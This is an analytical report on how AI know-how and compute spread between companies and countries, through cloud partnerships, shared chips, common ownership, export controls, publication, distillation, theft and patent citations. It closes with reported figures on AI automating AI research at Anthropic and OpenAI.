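The most detailed public account of the contracts is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which staff at the Federal Trade Commission based partly on internal documents that the companies had to hand over. It covers three partnerships. In each, the AI developer promised to spend much of the investment on its investor's own cloud:

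| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Publicly reported promise of cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

All three investors also build AI models of their own. Google therefore owns part of Anthropic, rents computers to it and competes with it.

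The table covers only these three partnerships and stops at January 2025, but the companies have other ties. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, joined funding rounds at OpenAI and xAI in late 2024. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. On the same day, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Developers can also use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, so Amazon and Microsoft each deal with both leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

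xAI used to look more independent, because it had its own supercomputer, Colossus. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts. Anthropic now reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. That would be $15 billion a year to the owner of a direct competitor.

### What a cloud provider can see

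Cloud providers can learn a lot from the developers they invest in. FTC staff found that several partnerships gave the provider access to some of the developer's core technology, including specifications of its newest models and the methods for building them. Early plans for one partnership included sharing insights into the algorithms for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. At least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

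In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. They can pick up the kind of tacit knowledge that a new hire would bring, without anyone having to change employers.

Providers also see business information. One received weekly revenue figures from its partner, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the computing that AI companies would need. A provider that sells access to many companies' models can see which models its customers use, including those from developers it has no stake in. This usage shows which sizes and prices of model sell well, but not how to train a better one.

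Under these contracts, know-how mostly passes from the developer to the cloud provider. For OpenAI's methods to reach Anthropic this way, somebody at a shared provider would have to pass them on. FTC staff documented no case of that. One company's internal papers did mention the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research, but in that case the provider itself would be doing the copying. The study covered only three partnerships, and the commission blacked out much of the published text, so the absence of a known leak is weak evidence that none has happened. However, a provider would have a lot to lose from a leak because its other customers might leave.

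Several partnerships also restricted the developer from sharing the benefits with other cloud companies. At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Such contract terms favour one cloud company over the others, wherever those companies are based.

Microsoft's experience suggests that access to the technology isn't enough to build a frontier model. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work itself. Nearly three years later, Microsoft was not among the eight companies in the earlier table of best scores. It may have lacked the tacit knowledge to use what it had, or it may have chosen not to try. Executives at one cloud provider, which the FTC didn't name, agreed that paying to develop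 the same thing twice made no sense.

A leak through a provider would also have to be faster than the other channels to matter. In the earlier example, a company hires someone who knows a widely shared secret every 2.4 months on average. If a provider took a month to learn the secret and another six to leak it, the company would usually have learned it from a new hire by then.

One developer's knowledge can also help another less directly, through chip design. Anthropic works with Amazon's engineers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. One participant told the FTC that this kind of joint design had improved the performance per dollar of the provider's chips. If Amazon then rents the improved chip to other developers, they benefit from what Anthropic knows about training models, even though Anthropic hasn't shared that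 knowledge with them.

### The same chips for everyone

A supplier can shorten one company's lead over another without passing information between them. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a model's score, and company A has twice as much compute as company B, so A leads by 5 points. If both companies double their compute every six months, B is six months behind. Then both buy a new generation of chips, and their compute starts doubling every three months. A is still 5 points ahead, but B now needs only three months to reach A's current score.

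A shared chip supplier helps any company that can buy its chips, at home or abroad. It contributes to a national lead only if foreign companies can't get the chips or have to wait longer for them.

Some domestic companies have had to wait for chips too. In late 2023, AI developers reported waits of several months to rent chips from the big cloud providers. One said it was impossible to get any without an existing contract or paying in advance. A cloud provider wrote in an internal document that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for a short time. Shortages favour companies that have already signed long contracts, so a start-up in San Francisco could wait longer for chips than a large foreign company with a contract.

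A better Nvidia chip helps nearly every American AI company, while a better version of Google's own chip, the TPU, helps Google and the customers it chooses to supply. Google can use each new version first and decide how many to rent out. When the FTC staff wrote their report, customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud.

In principle this could give Google a lead for as long as its chips were better. But Google DeepMind has held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index only twice since March 2023, for 45 days in total. The chips may have saved Google money without giving it better models, or they may not have been far enough ahead of Nvidia's.

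Amazon's chips were also available only through its own cloud, and switching to another company's chips is slow. Developers have to rewrite the software that controls the chips, because Nvidia and Amazon each have software that works only on their own. Changing clouds can also be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving its code 17 months later. American companies have recently caught up with each other in a few months, so a company that started switching when a rival got better chips might finish long after the rival had lost its lead. Anthropic reduces this risk by using several suppliers.

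### An owner with shares in both

Economists use the term common ownership when the same investors own parts of competing companies. In the standard theory, managers try to please their shareholders, and shareholders who also own part of a rival care about the rival's profits. Company 1 then tries to maximise

π₁ + λπ₂

Here π₁ is the company's own profit, π₂ is its rival's, and λ is the weight the company's managers put on the rival's profit. The companies compete as usual if λ is 0 and behave as if they had merged if λ is 1.

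Suppose the leading AI company could sell its rival an idea, and the sale would cost the leader $10 million in profit, net of the payment, and earn the rival $30 million. The leader would refuse if it gave the rival's profit no weight (λ = 0) but agree if λ were above one third. An investor with 10 percent of the leader and 5 percent of the rival would favour the deal, since it would lose $1 million on one holding and gain $1.5 million on the other. But the leader's other shareholders would together lose $9 million, so the investor would need real influence over the company to secure the deal.

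Cloud providers that invest in AI companies have limited formal influence over them. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by FTC staff, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. However, one person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

Economists disagree about how much common ownership affects competition. The best-known evidence is about airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised US ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later re-examined the result and concluded that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than from who owned the airlines. Critics also doubt that an investment fund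 that owns a few percent of an airline can influence fares on a particular route, or would try to.

In a 2019 theoretical paper, Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed that common ownership can lead companies to spend more on research if discoveries spill over easily. A company normally gets nothing when its discovery helps a competitor, but shareholders who own both companies share in the benefit. This would partly solve the problem that worried Gilson about California, that companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they expect to lose. If little spills over, common ownership may just make the companies compete less.

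Owning part of one developer can also make a supplier less willing to serve the others. Suppose a cloud provider could earn $20 million by renting chips to a start-up, but the start-up would then take $100 million in profit from a developer that the provider owns 30 percent of. The provider would lose $30 million on its shares, so it would refuse the deal. If it also owned 15 percent of the start-up, it would get back $15 million and gain $5 million overall. FTC staff raised the possibility that providers would restrict other developers' access to computing, but didn't claim that any had.

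Until recently, only a few large investors could own shares in more than one of these companies. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*. Ordinary investment funds can now own shares in both, as they do with competing airlines. Foreign funds can buy the same shares, so ownership may cross borders much more easily than chips do.

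Investors sometimes face pressure to choose a side. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accused it of telling investors not to fund rivals such as xAI (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). A jury found that he had sued too late, so its verdict didn't settle whether the accusation was true. If a leading company could stop its investors from funding rivals, it would share fewer owners with those rivals, and they would find it harder to raise money.

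### When rivals cut each other off

A commercial tie can end abruptly when one partner changes hands. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers several companies' AI models, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms by training its own models on the output of OpenAI's models.

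The immediate damage to Cursor would have been small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and customers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts. Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor, so the business OpenAI had turned down could go to another American company.

OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended the deadline on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to supply its GPT-6 models, including Astra. The deal has stronger protections covering how SpaceX can use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build two days before the announcement. Neither company explained the reversal. Clubic reports some speculation, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before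 going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computers to OpenAI.

Anthropic had cut off rivals before. In June 2025 it restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI staff had used the models for internal comparisons before a major launch. AI Central notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones.

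In these disputes, being in the same country didn't make the companies trust one another. Close domestic competitors may have more reason to cut each other off than distant foreign ones do. But OpenAI and SpaceX could repair their relationship in about three months because they needed only each other's agreement. An American chip supplier and a Chinese AI company may also need permission from both governments.

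Anthropic's deal with SpaceX could matter more for the national lead than the dispute over Cursor. If xAI falls behind, SpaceX can rent more of its computers to Anthropic or another company that can make better use of them, and the chips would still be used for American models. A country with an active market in computing therefore depends less on any one company than one where companies don't rent out their chips.

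### Where the chips can go

The United States appears to have far more AI computing capacity than any other country. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) reports estimates that it had 74 percent of known AI supercomputer capacity by July 2025, compared with 14 percent for China and 4.8 percent for the European Union. That is about five times China's capacity, or half the ratio Abiri gave for the same year.

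These shares come from a count that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Chinese companies have good reason to hide their best machines, especially if they contain smuggled chips, so China's true share may be larger. But Chinese news outlets reported in March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Some of it was poorly built or in remote places where connections were too slow.

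Nvidia once supplied about 95 percent of China's advanced AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The United States began restricting sales in 2022, then loosened the rules for one of Nvidia's older chips, the H200, in January 2026. One condition was that exports to China couldn't exceed half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

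The Chinese government then held up most of the deliveries because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the three months to late October, but on 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so even a full delivery would have left Chinese buyers with older equipment than American buyers had.

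Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of the biggest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Google was therefore renting computers to a Chinese AI company while also owning part of Anthropic. American officials had advised that export controls didn't cover this kind of service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

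The US government changed that in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands. The rule also covers data centres that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

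China may have rented far more chips than it bought. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is more than four times Nvidia's direct sales to China, annualised from the last quarter. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue overall because it has a backlog of other orders. If American companies placed many of those orders, the rules will move chips from their Chinese competitors to them.

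Chinese companies could therefore rent computing across the border fairly freely throughout the period when their models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months, so it is hard to credit the American lead entirely to export controls. The new rule should provide a better test. If access to American chips was important, Chinese companies should fall further behind during 2027, once they finish training on the computers they already have.

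Chinese AI companies may not fall behind for long. China refused hundreds of thousands of H200s, giving up computing power now in the hope of having a stronger chip industry later. Companies that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips have to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers more money and more customers to learn from. Closing the border to Nvidia's chips could therefore lengthen the American lead for a few years but shorten it afterwards.

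### Allies and American clouds abroad

The rules affect some foreign companies more than others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. A French or British company can therefore improve with each new generation of chips, as its American competitors do. The European Union's small share of computing probably has more to do with money than with the rules. Haag puts private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States, about $50 billion in the EU and $28 billion in Britain.

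American data centres abroad are also hard to assign to one country. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States as long as they report monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. Patel estimated in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If they can't get licences, the same buildings may soon be training American models.

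## Publication, imitation and theft

A government can stop chips at the border, but it can do little to stop a paper from spreading once it is online. American AI companies used to publish many of their best ideas, and rivals in every country could read them the same day. The companies now publish much less, so a foreign rival has to work out the unpublished ideas from their products, train its own model on the products' answers, or steal their secrets.

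### From open papers to closed reports

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. The paper described the design and training settings in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and Google also released code. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model a year later, and Chinese developers have since built on the design too.

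OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. But its GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, ran to about a hundred pages and left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its own rules and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. American rivals have matched nearly all the record-setting models in the earlier table within six months, so a paper delayed that long mostly helps companies further behind.

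The leading American companies now publish long accounts of each new model's safety tests and benchmark scores, but very little about how they trained it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai usually release a model's weights and a paper on its design and training, but not the training data. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists some of the larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, as available only through an online service.

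American companies release some weights too, though not those of their best models. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data the open model scores about 9 points lower than GPT-5, which is nearly eight months of progress at the current rate. The same data include an estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

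### What a product reveals

When a launch shows that something can be done, rivals may try experiments that didn't seem worth the money before. Suppose a company thinks a new training method has a 10 percent chance of working. A serious attempt would cost $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million. The attempt has an expected value of only $10 million, so the company doesn't make it. Then a competitor releases a model that almost certainly depends on some version of the method. If the company now raises its estimate of its own chance of success to 50 percent, the expected value rises to $50 million and it goes ahead.

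The product's behaviour also rules out some explanations of how it works. Its speed and price give a rough idea of the model's size, and its mistakes can show what the developer did or didn't train it to do. A company in Beijing can learn this roughly as quickly as one in San Francisco, if it can use the product or read what others write about it.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it published a handful of complete examples and disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. Two graphs showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. Competitors therefore knew what kind of training to try and that doing more of it would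 probably improve their models.

Outside researchers didn't know how OpenAI had rewarded o1-preview in training. Many guessed that OpenAI graded each step of the reasoning or searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and couldn't get either to work well at scale, as it explained in the paper it published with R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview, and DeepSeek had let people try an early version the previous November.

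The method that worked was simpler. DeepSeek gave its model questions with answers that a program could check, had it try each question several times and rewarded the correct attempts. It scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is how strongly the training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four are correct, earning a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Each correct attempt then gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are correct, each scores 0, so the model learns most from questions that it only sometimes gets right.

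With this training alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 percent to 71 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported 74 percent for o1 in September. The paper also described the extra stages that turned R1-Zero into R1, whose output was easier to read, and DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that let anyone use them, even to train other models.

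People in several countries did so quickly. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30. Perplexity, an American search company, released a modified R1 in February. Nvidia used R1's answers to train its own reasoning models, and the French company Mistral used a version of DeepSeek's scoring method for its first reasoning model in June. OpenAI's American rivals may have learned from the paper too, although Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, before R1 came out.

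DeepSeek already had part of what it needed when OpenAI released o1, because it had published the scoring method seven months earlier, in February 2024. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, with a paper describing a different form of reinforcement learning. So at least two Chinese companies released reasoning models within about four months of o1, without either waiting for the other to publish. This suggests that the idea wasn't very hard to find once people knew to look for it.

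### Training on another company's answers

Distillation gives a follower more than hints, because the follower can train its own model, the student, to produce answers similar to those of a stronger model, the teacher. It collects those answers by sending the teacher a large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1 or the models that led up to it, to improve six small models from the Qwen and Llama families.

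The student model learns the skills covered by the questions put to the teacher, and may miss others. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, notes that distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher can do or remove the need for computing power. Competitors also can't distill a model until they can query it, so they can't use a company's best model as a teacher while the company keeps it for internal use.

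American companies and officials made increasingly serious accusations during 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. By September Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million. The February figure is already twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six small models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges went into training, however.

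In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, and called it the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies claimed that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Later the same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a central group of them to people associated with Moonshot.

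China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, since developers everywhere use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, crediting original changes to the model's architecture instead.

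Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, though their dates would still be wrong.

Their claim about Kimi K3 is at least possible. They allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out only five weeks before K3. Five weeks would have been enough for post-training, in which a developer refines a finished base model, but hardly enough to train a large model from scratch. Moonshot could therefore be right that a new architecture improved K3 and still have used Claude's answers in post-training.

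Nobody has shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, which it roughly matched, though Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but training methods also improved between the two releases.

Tighter defences should provide better evidence. Anthropic claims early results show its new safeguards cutting the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of such safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead.

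The new limits on renting American chips abroad arrived in the same month, so if Chinese companies fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the safeguards and how much to the chip limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect post-training first and the chip limits to affect the large training runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If he's right, minor updates should slow down before major releases do.

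American companies distil each other's models too, as Musk's admission about xAI showed. Know-how can also flow from China to America. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a *South China Morning Post* claim that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had released that model's weights, so Thinking Machines wouldn't have needed to hide this.

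### Warning one another

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported the arrangement in April, and OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.

The companies have good reason to cooperate, because a distiller that one blocks can move to another. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra because Anthropic had tightened its defences. The report relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm it.

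This cooperation excludes Chinese companies almost by definition, since they are its main targets. But the American companies are trying to detect suspicious customers, which they can do without telling one another how they train their models. Their cooperation could therefore make American ideas take longer to reach China without helping them reach other American companies any sooner.

Competition law limits how much the companies share about the copying of their models. They aren't sure what they may legally tell each other, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The Trump administration has proposed a centre for sharing this information, and clearer rules might encourage the companies to share more.

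### What comes with a downloaded model

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, study its design and train it further on its own data. It can also distil the model without the risk that the developer will close its account. The company doesn't need to be near the developer or know anyone who works there.

The download doesn't include the training data, most of the software used in training, or the failed experiments. Someone who wants to make a small improvement may not need them, but a company that wants to train a better model from scratch has to replace them all, and it also needs enough chips.

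Mistral's Medium 3.5 scores about 8 points below Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in the same month, so any French company could download a better model than Mistral, France's leading developer, could train. Ding's argument about adoption applies here, since a country that mainly wants to use AI can get most of what it needs from open-weight models.

The leading companies gain less from open-weight models because they already have better ones. The size of the open models' lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months in 2026. It recalculated the index many times using random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of these trials. The average lag would have been six months if the open model had needed to score higher than the closed one on the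 ordinary index.

The four-month lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025. The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and the estimate leaves out closed models that companies haven't released.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. They described Google's TPU chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one machine. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up while still at Google, and he later founded a start-up of his own. Google didn't discover the copying until the end of 2023.

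The case proves that an employee can take valuable AI secrets for a long time without anyone noticing, but not that a leading Chinese developer used them. Much of what Ding took concerned chips that Google doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so a start-up in China would have had to adapt the ideas to other hardware. Thieves who get caught are also likely to be the less careful ones, and the number of successful thefts is unknown.

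Files about chips and clusters would help a rival prepare for future training runs. Stolen weights would give the rival a finished frontier model at once, though with the same gaps as any other downloaded model. Aschenbrenner worried more about stolen algorithms, which a rival could use to build the next model.

Theft is probably more useful to foreign companies than to domestic ones. An American company that wants to know how a rival trains its models can hire people who have worked there, and if it uses stolen files, a court can order it to stop. American courts could try Ding because he lived in California, but they would have a much harder time stopping a company in China from using files it already had.

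### How well published ideas cross borders

Published ideas may still spread faster within their home country. Patents can be used to test this, because each one cites earlier inventions and lists the countries of its inventors or owners. *International Knowledge Flows* (1999), by the economists Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg, examined patents from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It found that inventors in the same country were typically 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite one another than to cite inventors from other countries, and that these citations came sooner.

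For AI, Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*, counted citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023. These are some of their totals:

| Citing patents from | Citations to US patents | Citations to Chinese patents | Citations to EU patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 759,316 | 26,331 | 64,807 |
| China | 137,950 | 590,617 | 21,467 |
| European Union | 55,021 | 4,921 | 19,498 |

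Chinese patents cite American ones about five times as often as American patents cite Chinese ones. Patents in both countries mostly cite domestic patents, but this would happen in a country with many patents even if borders made no difference. To correct for size, one can multiply the two domestic citation totals, divide by the product of the two cross-border totals, and take the square root. The result would be 1 if inventors cited foreign patents as readily as domestic ones.

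The figure is about 11 for the United States and China but only about 2 for the United States and the EU, so ideas seem to cross much more easily between the United States and the EU. These figures exaggerate the effect of borders, because companies often cite their own earlier patents. Many Chinese patents are also written in Chinese, which makes them harder for American inventors to find.

Santarlasci and colleagues then used a gravity model, which economists developed to explain trade. It predicts more citations between countries that produce a lot and fewer between countries that are far apart. In its simplest version, doubling the distance between two countries was associated with about 34 percent fewer citations. That figure fell to about 5 percent after they accounted for how many AI patents each country had and how similar their technologies were. Sharing a language was still associated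 with more than 50 percent more citations. Shared EU membership made no clear difference.

The model shows which countries cite one another, but it does not measure how long ideas take to cross a border or isolate the advantage of being in the same country. Jaffe and Trajtenberg's finding that domestic citations come sooner is more relevant, though the patents they studied are decades old. As in the studies of non-competes, patents also leave out whatever companies keep secret.

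*Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen, 2024) tracked American job advertisements for AI work from 2007 to 2019. It measured how far each area was from the nearest place that had already produced many AI papers and patents. For each extra 200 kilometres, the growth in AI jobs' share of advertisements was lower by 17 percent of the typical area's growth.

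Distance from places that produced papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from places that produced patents, even though anyone with an internet connection could read most of the papers. Travel times and time zones didn't explain the effect, but state borders explained about a fifth of it. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to move to another state, which would slow the spread of tacit knowledge. National borders are usually harder to move across, so they might have a larger effect, but the study didn't test this.

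### Who gains most from each channel

Papers and open weights reach every country at the same time, but the job study suggests that people near the researchers still make better use of them. Publication gives American companies little national advantage today, because the best American developers publish little that would help a rival. Chinese companies publish more, and as noted earlier, this can lengthen the American lead.

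In the two-country example, the home leader starts 2.85 months ahead of the best foreign company. Suppose foreign companies start publishing every idea immediately, while home companies remain secretive. The leader gains the 270 foreign ideas it was missing, but the best foreign company gains only the 45 it was missing from other foreign companies, so the national lead rises to 5.1 months. The leader's home rival also gains the 270 ideas, so the company lead doesn't change.

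Distillation, imitation and theft reduce the home country's lead. Domestic rivals can use these methods too, but have less need to. For a company in Beijing, they may be the fastest ways to learn what an American company hasn't published. If they cut the time it takes for ideas from the home country to get abroad from nine months to six, the lead in the example falls from 5.1 months to 3, which is close to its starting value.

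The warnings that American companies share could restore part of that lead. In this example, each month by which they delay the spread of American ideas abroad adds 0.7 months to the national lead, as long as ideas still spread as quickly at home.

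## What changes when AI does the AI research

Most of the ways know-how leaves a company depend on people. If AI systems inside one company made most of its discoveries, fewer people might know about each one, and new discoveries might come faster than employees quit. A competitor across the street would then have less of an advantage over one in Beijing.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Lead" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI did at least large parts of the task under close direction in more than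 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work entirely alone.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records and Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model, also Anthropic's own product, rated how automated it was. The share of tasks that were automated also doesn't measure how much of the company's progress came from them.

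OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI wants to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

### Twice as fast

A company can hand a lot of work to AI without making much more progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

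METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of speed-up.

METR's main result, from November, was that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

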